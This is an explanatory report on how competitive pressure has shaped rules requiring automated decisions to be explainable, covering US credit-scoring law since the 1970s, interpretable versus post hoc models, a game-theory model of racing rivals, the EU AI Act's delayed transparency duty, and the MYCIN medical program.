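# How competitive pressure has affected requirements that automated decisions be explainable

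## What explanation rules require and how competition could weaken them

An explanation requirement is a rule that someone must be able to learn why an automated system made a particular decision. US lawmakers wrote an early one for consumer credit in the 1970s. It requires a lender that refuses an applicant to send an adverse action notice giving its reasons. Governments, regulators and armed forces have since had to decide whether to require similar explanations for medical software, trading algorithms and weapons. Developers of the most capable AI models now face a related choice about whether to preserve a readable chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer.

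Competition is an obvious possible cause when a rule requiring explanations weakens. Explaining decisions takes money and time, and a firm or an army that spends them may fall behind one that doesn't. But a rule can also fail because explanations cost too much regardless of what rivals do, because a company wants to protect a trade secret, because nobody knows how to explain the system, because lawmakers oppose regulation on principle, or because no inspector ever checks. Telling these causes apart takes a careful reading of what the rule originally required.

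### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) describe how she might be told that she earned £30,000 a year and would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. They call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a slightly different situation in which the result would have changed. It could help her understand the refusal, contest it, or learn what to change before she applies again.

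An answer that serves one of these purposes can fail another. The income figure gives her a target, and grounds for a complaint if the lender recorded her salary wrongly. But it is nearly useless for finding out whether her sex counted against her, since income and sex could both have mattered.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) found that when US law expects people to explain a decision, they usually have to show how particular facts affected the outcome. A useful explanation answers at least one of these questions: what the main factors were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. A lender can often find the answers by rerunning an application with a single entry altered to see whether the result changes. This doesn't require publishing the software, which weakens the objection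 that explanations give away trade secrets.

European law has moved towards this kind of answer. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the assessment company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Eight years earlier, Wachter and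 colleagues had found no binding right to explanation in that law.

The applicant is only one possible audience. A loan officer who sees a low score on a screen has to decide whether to rely on it, and needs to know what the score reflects and when it tends to mislead. The EU's AI Act treats the two separately. *Article 13* requires that high-risk systems be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), makes the consumer's case for that right: people who cannot see why a decision went against them cannot challenge it. (BEUC is the European consumer organisation, and it lobbied for Article 86.)

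Regulators need a different kind of explanation, because a bank examiner cares less about one applicant than about whether the bank understands how its model works across thousands. In *Managing explanations*, written for the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) treat explainability as essential for regulatory compliance and consumer trust, and warn that complex models make it hard to achieve in critical business uses.

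Several other safeguards resemble explanation closely enough that a rule-maker can easily substitute one for it. A lender might disclose in general terms how its system works, including the data it uses and its error rate, but a refused applicant still wouldn't know why she was refused. Testing can reveal patterns that no single explanation would. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a loan system that approves more men than women when other factors are held equal, which is visible only in the aggregate results. Those results can't show whether the system treated a particular woman fairly. Human approval doesn't supply a reason either if the officer who signs off a refusal doesn't know what produced the score. Any of these safeguards may protect people better than an explanation would in a given field, but a regulator who replaces explanations with tests has still given up the explanation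 requirement.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) attributes regulators' demand for explanations to legal habit, since giving reasons for decisions is common practice in both making and applying rules. The practice has always had limits because explaining takes time and effort. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals require this of new doctors but not experienced ones. A person can usually reconstruct their reasons afterwards, but an automated system keeps no record of its decisions unless someone designs it to. Developers therefore have to spend money on explanations before anyone asks for one, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that this burden could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

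### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A developer can meet a requirement to explain automated decisions in two ways. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its workings serve as the explanation. The other is to build the model that predicts best and add a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces afterwards and which may not match what the model did.

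The best-known case for interpretable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the reader can't tell which. Even an explanation that always predicts the same outcome as the model might reach it in a different way. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in US data, so an explanation method could reproduce the predictions with a rule about race that the model never used.

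The argument matters more if simple models predict well. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables whose columns represent something recognisable. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, competing algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then fixing them.

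Rudin's central example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest from more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a list of three if-then rules using age, sex and number of past offences, and the two are about equally accurate on records from Broward County, Florida. The long questionnaire is also prone to error. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one.

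An algorithm produced those three rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the designer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. At λ = 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Searches of this kind are hard in general, though this one took under a minute.

Even where simple models perform well, companies sell black boxes because, Rudin argues, there is no obvious way to charge for three short rules. COMPAS is a black box because it is a trade secret, and it might well count as interpretable if its owner published it. Competition matters here only indirectly. Sellers keep their models secret to protect them from imitators, and would do so even if opacity brought no gain in accuracy. Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions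 wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

The usual reply is that some tasks do lose accuracy when the model must be interpretable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) addresses Rudin's claim directly. Its black box scored 0.917 on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An interpretable model trained on the same outcome scored 0.900, so the black box ranked 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. The study also found that post hoc explanations recovered most of what the interpretable model would have shown, and concluded that an accurate black box with such explanations is a good trade-off. That may be true on average, but a small average gap doesn't help an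 applicant who gets one of the wrong explanations, which was Rudin's point.

Other comparisons suggest that the size of the loss depends on the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews an experiment on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models won by a limited margin, and a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a wider gap where data have very many dimensions or patterns are subtle. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that, across 216 tabular datasets, methods that search for the sparsest model take significantly longer to train. Rudin concedes that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but had not encountered such a task.

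Rudin's argument is close to its strongest in lending, because credit files are tables, and is much weaker for medical images or written language. Even in lending, though, a "nearly as accurate" model may not reassure a firm whose competitor is slightly better at identifying borrowers who will repay.

### A game between two lenders

An invented example shows how a small advantage can undo a rule that two competing firms would both rather keep. Two lenders each choose whether to keep giving explanations or drop them. A lender that drops them can use a more accurate model and answer applicants faster, so it takes business from the other. If both drop them, neither has an advantage, and both are slightly worse off than before because customers trust them less. The numbers stand for profits.

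| | Rival keeps explanations | Rival drops explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps explanations | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 4, rival 18 |
| Firm drops explanations | Firm 18, rival 4 | Firm 9, rival 9 |

If its rival keeps explanations, a firm earns 10 by keeping them too and 18 by dropping them. If the rival drops them, the firm earns 4 by keeping them and 9 by dropping them. Dropping them is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both firms drop them and earn 9 when they could have earned 10. Competitive pressure here means the expected loss to a firm, army or state that bears a burden its rivals avoid. In this example, it is the fall from 10 to 4.

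If a regulator fines firms 50 for dropping explanations and catches 4% of offenders, the expected fine is 2. A firm then earns 16 by dropping explanations and 10 by keeping them if its rival keeps them, or 7 and 4 if its rival drops them, so both firms still drop them. If the regulator catches 20% of offenders under the same law and with the same fine, the expected fine is 10. Dropping explanations then earns 8 rather than 10 if the rival keeps them, and −1 rather than 4 if the rival drops them, so both firms keep them.

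At detection rates between those two, the market settles with one lender explaining its decisions and the other not. For example, a 12% chance of detection makes the expected fine 6. If its rival complies, a firm gets 12 by dropping explanations and 10 by keeping them. If its rival has already dropped them, the firm gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by keeping them. A regulator might conclude that one firm was honest and the other wasn't, even though both face the same incentives.

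So rivalry and weak enforcement can together explain why a rule fails. In this game, rivalry gives competitors a motive to break the rule, and lax inspection gives them the opportunity. It makes sense to ask which of the two changed shortly before the rule failed.

The payoffs may also help distinguish the effects of rivalry from those of cost. Both firms prefer 10 each to 9 each, so both should welcome a well-enforced rule that binds them equally. If explanations were instead so expensive that each firm would earn 12 when both dropped them, both would lobby for repeal, even if the rule had never put either at a disadvantage to the other. When an industry opposes a rule that covers all its members, cost or secrecy is the more likely motive, unless they have foreign rivals outside the rule's reach.

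### Races to the bottom and to the top

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) takes the same logic further with a model of n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. For each team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

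Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Trimming its safety level by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that event it has made disaster likelier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and disaster is as likely as not. Five teams push the risk to 80%. If the two teams dislike each other half as much, the risk falls to zero. Information, surprisingly, does harm here: once the two bitter rivals learn their own capabilities, or each other's, the risk rises from one half to two thirds.

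The model applies only partly to explanations. It assumes a single race for a single prize, while lenders and hospital suppliers compete year after year and can share a market, which ought to reduce the pressure. It also assumes that a team that cuts corners suffers from the resulting disaster along with everyone else. When a lender stops explaining refusals, most of the harm falls on the people it refuses, so the lender has less reason to avoid cutting corners than the model's teams do.

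There is good evidence that competition can also strengthen regulation. The political scientist David Vogel argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that free trade often strengthens health, safety and environmental standards rather than weakening them. In his best-known case, carmakers developed the technology to meet California's strict exhaust limits because the state was too large a market to abandon. Having paid for the technology, they pressed their own governments for similar limits, which would hold back competitors who had not. Vogel called this the California effect.

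Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, tested the idea worldwide. Two countries had comprehensive car emission standards by 1976, and 67 had them by 2009, including 36 developing countries, although no treaty required them to. The politics fit Vogel's account quite closely. When Europe debated the US limits, Germany and Britain, which exported many cars, proposed adopting them, but France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed them. In China, companies that already had the technology lobbied for European standards, and the government adopted them in 2000 even though domestic firms strongly opposed them.

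This does not happen everywhere. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what US states spent on cutting pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994, and found that California's example played "at best a minor role". The findings may differ because cars cross borders and must meet the rules wherever they are sold, whereas factories stay in one place. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introduction to a volume of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reports both movement towards stricter standards and continuing differences between countries.

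A strict explanation rule in one country could affect automated decisions elsewhere, depending on whether the organizations making them sell abroad. A company that sells diagnostic software in many countries may find it cheaper to build one version that explains its results than to maintain a second version that doesn't. A bank that lends only to local residents has no foreign sales to protect, so a strict rule in another country gives it no reason to change. The same is true of an army, which doesn't sell its targeting decisions.

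### Telling rivalry from other causes

Since theory allows competition to push in either direction, each case has to turn on its own history. The test is the same for credit, medicine, trading, weapons and frontier AI:

- What did the rule demand, and for whom?
- What changed?
- Who pressed for the change?
- What reasons did they give?
- Does rivalry explain the change, or does cost, secrecy, ideology, technical difficulty or weak enforcement explain it better?

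Each requirement has one of four outcomes. It is kept if the same people can still learn the same kind of thing about a decision. It is weakened if it survives but covers fewer decisions, accepts a less detailed explanation, starts later or goes largely unenforced. It is dropped if the authorities repeal it or replace it with something else, such as testing. It is never adopted if the field developed without one. This last outcome is the hardest to attribute to competition, since there may be no policy decision to examine. A rejected proposal, with a record of who opposed it, is much better evidence than the absence of any proposal.

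The reasons companies give for seeking relief from explanation rules should be treated with caution. They have an incentive to cite foreign competitors, because that sounds more public-spirited than citing their own costs or secrets. Better evidence of competitive pressure would be customers leaving for a rival that explained less, or a change that came soon after a competitor's advance. If the same change also happened where there was no rival, competition is less likely to be the cause.

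Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be interpretable to their users. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the four headings, this counts as weakened because the duty remains in the law but starts sixteen months later than planned.

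The European Commission, which proposed the change, cited consultations that had revealed problems in putting the Act into effect. When the European Parliament announced its vote in June 2026, it said the aim was to help companies comply. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) points to the phrase "protecting Europe's competitiveness" in the language around the law, alongside talk of simplification and lighter burdens. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and says that Brussels has only gained time. Fear of falling behind may have made the delay easier to vote for, but the stated reasons don't rule out that legislators would have postponed rules that were not ready to apply even without foreign competition.

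## Credit scoring, 1970 to 2007: lenders are made to give reasons

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 entitled Americans to part of an explanation when a lender turned them down. If the lender had relied on a report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments, it had to say so and give the bureau's name and address. It didn't have to say what in the report had counted against the applicant. Leonor Sullivan, a member of the House of Representatives' banking committee, complained in 1975 that many people then went to the bureau and found nothing in their file that looked bad. Her complaint is in the White House's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the file of reports and memos that officials assembled when President Gerald Ford was deciding whether to sign a stronger law.

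### From a discrimination law to a right to reasons

The stronger law grew out of a campaign against sex discrimination. At Sullivan's urging, a national commission on consumer finance held hearings in May 1972 on how lenders treated women. Sullivan believed that no state then banned sex discrimination in lending and that nobody had introduced a bill in Congress to ban it. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B.

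The 1974 Act gave refused applicants no right to reasons, but the Federal Reserve proposed one in its draft rules. Sullivan feared that lenders would challenge its power to require reasons, so she tried to add the right to the statute. Her amendment failed in committee on an 18 to 18 vote, and the House passed its bill without it.

The Senate was more receptive. Its banking committee argued that lenders who must explain their decisions are less likely to base them on race or sex, and that applicants who know the reason can correct a mistake or apply again when their circumstances change. The committee also expected explanations to make lending more competitive. It found that nearly all lenders told rejected applicants only that they had been turned down, apparently because no law required more and because explaining took effort and could be embarrassing.

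Negotiators from the two chambers kept the Senate's provision and tightened it. The Senate had asked lenders for a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies. Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) made a statement of reasons adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The bill was popular, and Ford signed it on 23 March 1976. His advisers were more interested in its ban on religious discrimination, which they hoped would answer criticism of his response to the Arab boycott. Ford mentioned the right to reasons in only one sentence of his signing statement.

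A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. "Adverse action" covers a refusal, the withdrawal of existing credit, a change in its terms, and an offer of substantially less than the applicant asked for. It doesn't cover a refusal to lend more to someone who is already behind on payments. The lender can send its reasons without being asked, or it can tell the applicant she has 60 days to ask for them and answer within 30 days of her request. Lenders that handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year can communicate all of this orally.

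The Federal Reserve published a revised Regulation B for comment in July 1976 and scheduled two days of hearings that August, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Proposed Revision of Regulation B Implementing the 1976 Amendments* (1976). The right to reasons took effect in March 1977.

### What counts as a specific reason

The Senate committee thought a short checklist would do and did not want long personal letters. It printed examples from witnesses but warned that they were "not necessarily ideal". One had boxes for the lender to tick for length of employment, lack of credit references, time in residence, income and too many other debts. In another, the lender told the applicant that his income was below its minimum and invited him to write back if he had other income not shown on the form. The second example is much more useful because the applicant learns what might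 change the decision.

Regulation B's official commentary explains how lenders should choose their reasons. It is now maintained by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that took over the regulation in 2011. *Comment for 1002.9* sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. If an employee made the decision by judgment, or refused an applicant who had passed the automated score, the reasons must come from what that employee reviewed. A lender that automatically rejects anyone with a past bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as a reason.

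These rules are strict about accuracy but require very little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, or how long would have been enough. It must also disclose a factor whose connection with repayment the applicant may not see, such as the commentary's example of "age of automobile", so an accurate reason may make no sense to her.

### How a scorecard produces reasons

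By the mid-1970s large lenders were replacing the judgment of loan officers with scorecards. A scorecard assigns points for each of several characteristics of an applicant, typically eight to twelve. The lender approves applicants whose total reaches a cutoff and refuses the rest.

The lender derives the points from its own records. It takes a sample of past loans, separates those that customers repaid from those that went bad, and looks for characteristics that distinguish the two groups. *An Examination of the Conceptual Issues Involved in Developing Credit Scoring Models* (1981) names multiple discriminant analysis as the most widely used statistical method. The method weights each characteristic so that the average totals of the two groups are as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group.

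One large retailer gave the Senate figures that show how well credit scoring could work. Among customers who scored 180 to 189, payments were between two and eight months late on 10.23% of the money owed. That share fell steadily as scores rose, to 2.02% among customers who scored 330 or more.

A scorecard also makes it easy to see why an applicant failed. On a simple scorecard with three factors, an applicant might score 30 points out of a possible 90, well below the cutoff.

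| Factor | Maximum | Applicant | Average applicant | Shortfall from average | Shortfall from maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Use of existing credit | 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 30 | 65 | 35 | 60 |

The applicant lost 20 more points than average for her payment history, 10 more for her short credit history and 5 more for her use of existing credit, so the lender can list the reasons in that order. If her points are compared with the maximum instead, the last two reasons tie at 15. The tie is misleading because the average applicant also loses 10 points on use of existing credit but only 5 on length of history, so her short history is further from the average.

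The CFPB commentary allows the comparison with all applicants, a comparison with applicants whose total was at or just above the cutoff, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. If applicants who barely passed averaged 22 points for payment history, 20 for use of existing credit and 9 for length of history, the same woman would fall short by 12, 5 and 4. Payment history still comes first, but use of existing credit now outranks length of history. If the lender gave only two reasons, the second would depend on which method it had picked. The comparison with people who barely passed is probably more useful to her, since it shows what separated her from someone who got the loan.

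Both methods work because the score is a sum. The shortfalls of 20, 5 and 10 add up to 35, the gap between her total and the average applicant's, so every missing point comes from one factor. The lender needs only subtraction, and the explanation can't conflict with the model as a post hoc explanation can. Scores from later machine-learning models, in which factors interact, are much harder to divide up this way.

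Being able to explain a score doesn't make the score fair. Some senators objected that scorecards judged people by how similar applicants had behaved in the past, but most of the committee thought a carefully built scorecard was fairer than a loan officer's impressions. Noel Capon, a business professor, disagreed. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), he accepted that point scoring might be objective but argued that it also let lenders discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. His *Credit Scoring Systems* (1982) extended the criticism to what its abstract called the "currently fashionable" systems and the policy questions they raised. The right to reasons answers only part of this criticism, because it can reveal that a lender counted the age of someone's car but doesn't require the lender to justify counting it.

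### What lenders objected to

Cost was the main objection to giving reasons. Lenders told the Senate that a written explanation for every refusal would be expensive, and consumer groups replied that the lenders were exaggerating. The committee compromised by requiring lenders to give reasons only when an applicant asked. The federal Office of Consumer Affairs considered the extra cost negligible, because the 1970 Act already required nearly all of the same lenders to send a notice when a credit report had led to a refusal, and a lender could add its reasons to that notice.

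Three Republican senators objected to the proposed written notices. Jake Garn of Utah warned that they could cost millions of dollars and would push small firms out of lending. John Tower of Texas thought the paperwork might outweigh any benefit, and wanted supporters to show otherwise before the rule took effect. Jesse Helms of North Carolina cited a shopkeeper in Worcester, Massachusetts, who doubted that he and other small retailers could cope with the proposed rejection letter. Helms feared that large national firms or the government would end up controlling credit.

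Helms's objection concerns competition between large and small lenders, not any advantage a lender might gain by refusing to explain itself. A rule that applies equally to every lender can still favour the big ones, because designing a form and training staff cost less per customer when there are more customers. The allowance for lenders with 150 applications or fewer partly met this concern. It would have helped a corner shop that let regulars buy on credit, but not a retailer with 500 applications a year.

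Helms also disagreed with regulation on principle. He thought consumer credit should be left to the states, and noted that the commission on consumer finance had expected competition among lenders to correct their treatment of women without new legislation. But by the Senate committee's account, competition had not led lenders to explain refusals, even though giving reasons sometimes prompted applicants to supply missing information that allowed the lender to make a profitable loan. National BankAmericard, a credit card network, was already recommending that its member banks give reasons.

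None of the three senators complained that explanations would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the scores, perhaps because lenders had to name only the factors that mattered, not the points they attached to them or their cutoff. A competitor who collected a thousand refusal letters would learn roughly what was on the scorecard but little about how to copy it. Applicants would also find it hard to manipulate factors such as years in a job. Congress also limited secrecy by providing that the Act did not prevent courts from ordering lenders to produce their credit standards.

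Lenders seem to have cared at least as much about what they could put into the scorecard. They urged the Senate to let them score age, which they described as one of the best predictors of repayment. In figures from the retailer Montgomery Ward, customers aged 18 to 24 were two to eight months late on 7.95% of what they owed, compared with 1.63% for those aged 65 and over. Congress allowed age in a statistically sound scorecard as long as it didn't count against elderly applicants.

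### Reason codes and disclosed scores

A scorecard built from one lender's customers suited only that lender. In 1989 Fair Isaac, the leading scoring company, began selling a score that any lender could use, calculated from credit bureau records. It came with reason codes, which are standard phrases naming the factors that lowered the score. A lender no longer needed its own statisticians to score an applicant or to find out why the score was low.

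Ready-made codes created a new risk that a lender would copy them into a letter even when it had refused the applicant for some other reason. The commentary forbids this. Listing the factors that hurt an applicant's credit score doesn't satisfy the duty to give the reasons for the decision. If a lender turned down a man with a good score because his income was too low, the letter has to mention his income.

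Congress meanwhile expanded the requirement, although Garn and Tower had hoped that the Federal Reserve would exempt business loans. From 1989, lenders had to give business applicants written notice of their right to a written statement of reasons (Federal Reserve, 1999).

Many lenders also began using scores to charge riskier customers more, rather than only to accept or refuse them. This practice, called risk-based pricing, left a gap in the older rules, because a borrower who accepted an expensive loan had not been refused anything and might never learn that her credit record had raised the price. Congress addressed this in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of December 2003, which added a provision on risk-based pricing to the 1970 Act (Federal Register, 2021).

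Congress later required lenders to disclose the score as well. The Federal Register (2011) describes an amendment under which a notice based on a credit report must include the score the lender used, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit. A borrower could now see, for example, that she had scored 610 on a scale that ran to 850, which gave her a better idea of how far she had to go than a phrase on a checklist did.

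By 2003 lenders were cooperating with the requirement to give reasons. The Federal Reserve received about 750 comments when it revised Regulation B that year. Industry commenters opposed most of the major changes, but some suggested adding reasons to the model forms or making the existing ones clearer.

### Why competition did not undo the duty

The requirement remained in force and was extended during this period, while lenders competed hard for customers. This may be because it applied to all of them. A bank could not lawfully win business by leaving out explanations, and foreign lenders outside the law's reach posed no serious threat in car loans and store cards. In the earlier example of two competing firms, these conditions remove the penalty for being the only one to comply.

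Equal treatment can't be the whole explanation, though, because lenders could still have lobbied for repeal. There is little sign that they seriously tried after 1976, probably because compliance cost them little. Scorecards, which lenders were then adopting for speed and accuracy, made it almost free to find the reasons for a decision. They did not reduce postage, a large part of what worried Garn, and they can't explain why Congress adopted the duty, since in 1976 mainly the larger lenders used them.

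The law may have encouraged lenders to adopt scoring. The 1981 paper on credit scoring models attributes their interest in it partly to the growth of consumer debt and partly to concern about discrimination. A lender accused of bias could defend a statistical scorecard more easily than a loan officer's hunch, so commercial rivalry and legal risk both pushed lenders towards models that were easy to explain. In the 1970s and 1980s, these models predicted repayment well, and anyone could check them by hand. Credit scoring is therefore a weak test of whether an explanation requirement can withstand competition, because for most of the period lenders had little to gain by escaping the requirement.

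Lawsuits gave lenders a further reason to comply. The Senate committee expected private suits to be the main means of enforcement. An applicant could recover her actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and her lawyer's fees. In a class action, punitive damages could not exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever was lower.

The $500,000 ceiling was very low for the biggest lenders. Garn put 1% of Bank of America's net worth at $18 million, so the ceiling was less than 0.03% of the bank's net worth. Legal costs were a bigger deterrent. Garn described a case under the Truth in Lending Act, another consumer credit law, in which a customer won $100 because Chemical Bank had left a space blank on a form. The bank paid the customer's lawyer $25,000 and spent another $350,000 defending itself. Suits under that law rose from 415 in the 1972 financial year to 2,237 in 1975.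 Lenders had good reason to avoid similar suits over refusal letters, and the 1976 Act protected those who followed the Federal Reserve's official interpretations in good faith. This may also be why lenders later wanted more reasons on the model forms.

The threat of lawsuits was better at stopping lenders from omitting reasons than from giving false ones. An applicant who received no explanation knew it was missing. But an applicant whose letter said "length of employment" when the real reason was her neighbourhood had no easy way to find out. Private lawsuits could therefore make lenders send letters, but checking the letters' accuracy depended on federal examiners or on a court ordering the lender to open its files.

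### Whether the notices helped applicants

There is little good evidence on the effects of requiring lenders to give reasons. The Senate committee relied on lenders that had volunteered reasons before the law required them. These lenders reported that applicants often corrected or completed their information, which sometimes changed the decision. But they probably took more care over their explanations than lenders that give reasons only because they have to.

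*An Empirical Analysis of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* drew on a nationwide University of Michigan survey in which consumers reported whether lenders had refused them credit and what they thought the reasons were. Their answers can show how they understood the refusals, but not whether the reasons lenders gave were true or whether people who received reasons were more likely to get a loan the next time.

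The notices suggest that the benefit varied a great deal. Someone whose letter cites an unpaid debt can ask the bureau for her file and dispute the debt if it isn't hers. The White House papers show that enabling such requests for files was one purpose of the duty. "Too many other credit obligations" at least points to something she can change. "Time in residence" mostly means she has to wait, and the notice doesn't specify how long. None of these phrases gives her a target like the £45,000 salary in Wachter and colleagues' example.

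A proper test would compare refused applicants who received reasons with similar applicants who did not, but the law made that difficult by giving everyone the right to reasons at once. The closest alternative is to compare lenders that send reasons automatically with lenders that wait for a request, and see whose applicants more often correct an error or get approved when they reapply.

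## Medical software, 1970s to 2022: an exemption for advice a clinician can check

Programmers were building explanations into medical software before any regulator asked for them. In the 1970s a team at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism causing them. The team was convinced that doctors would reject advice they couldn't question, and thought doctors had rejected earlier statistical programs mainly for this reason.

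### How MYCIN explained its advice

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules that the team had drawn from specialists. Rule 037, in plainer words, runs as follows:

- If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), is shaped like a rod and can grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
- then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

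The numbers express how strongly the specialists would believe each conclusion if all the conditions were definitely true.

The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that could establish an identity and checked their conditions, which often meant trying further rules. When no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the answer. It recorded every goal and every rule it had tried.

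That record made explanations easy to produce. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN displayed its current goal, to find the organism's category, followed by Rule 037, with three conditions marked as established and the fourth still open. When the doctor typed WHY again, the program displayed the rule that needed the category in order to identify the organism. The doctor then used the command HOW to ask what had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, and MYCIN cited another rule. When the doctor asked the same about the staining result, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the earlier question.

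Like the reasons from a credit scorecard, these explanations matched the program's actual workings, because the screen showed the rules that had produced the advice. But a doctor who doubted Rule 037 could see that the program had used it without seeing why the rule should be believed. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team's review of the project, points out that MYCIN generally didn't distinguish a statistical pattern (meningitis outbreaks are more common in crowded housing) from a cause (streptomycin can make people deaf) or a definition.

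### Good advice that nobody used

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases chosen by a physician unfamiliar with its methods. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

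| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

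MYCIN had the highest overall rating, although the outside specialists objected to about a third of its prescriptions. The specialists disagreed a good deal among themselves, and ten cases are too few to tell whether MYCIN did better than the best of the Stanford doctors. The doctors who treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they tended to use several broad-spectrum drugs where one or none would have been enough.

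The study tested MYCIN's prescriptions but not its explanations. The best evidence on whether doctors wanted explanations is Teach and Shortliffe's 1981 survey, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. It asked 146 physicians to rate 15 features of a medical advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, so on average these doctors didn't consider perfect accuracy essential. But they weren't a typical group, since 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and the rest worked at Stanford or had ties to it. They were also describing what they would want from a program they hadn't used, which is weak evidence of what they would do on a busy ward.

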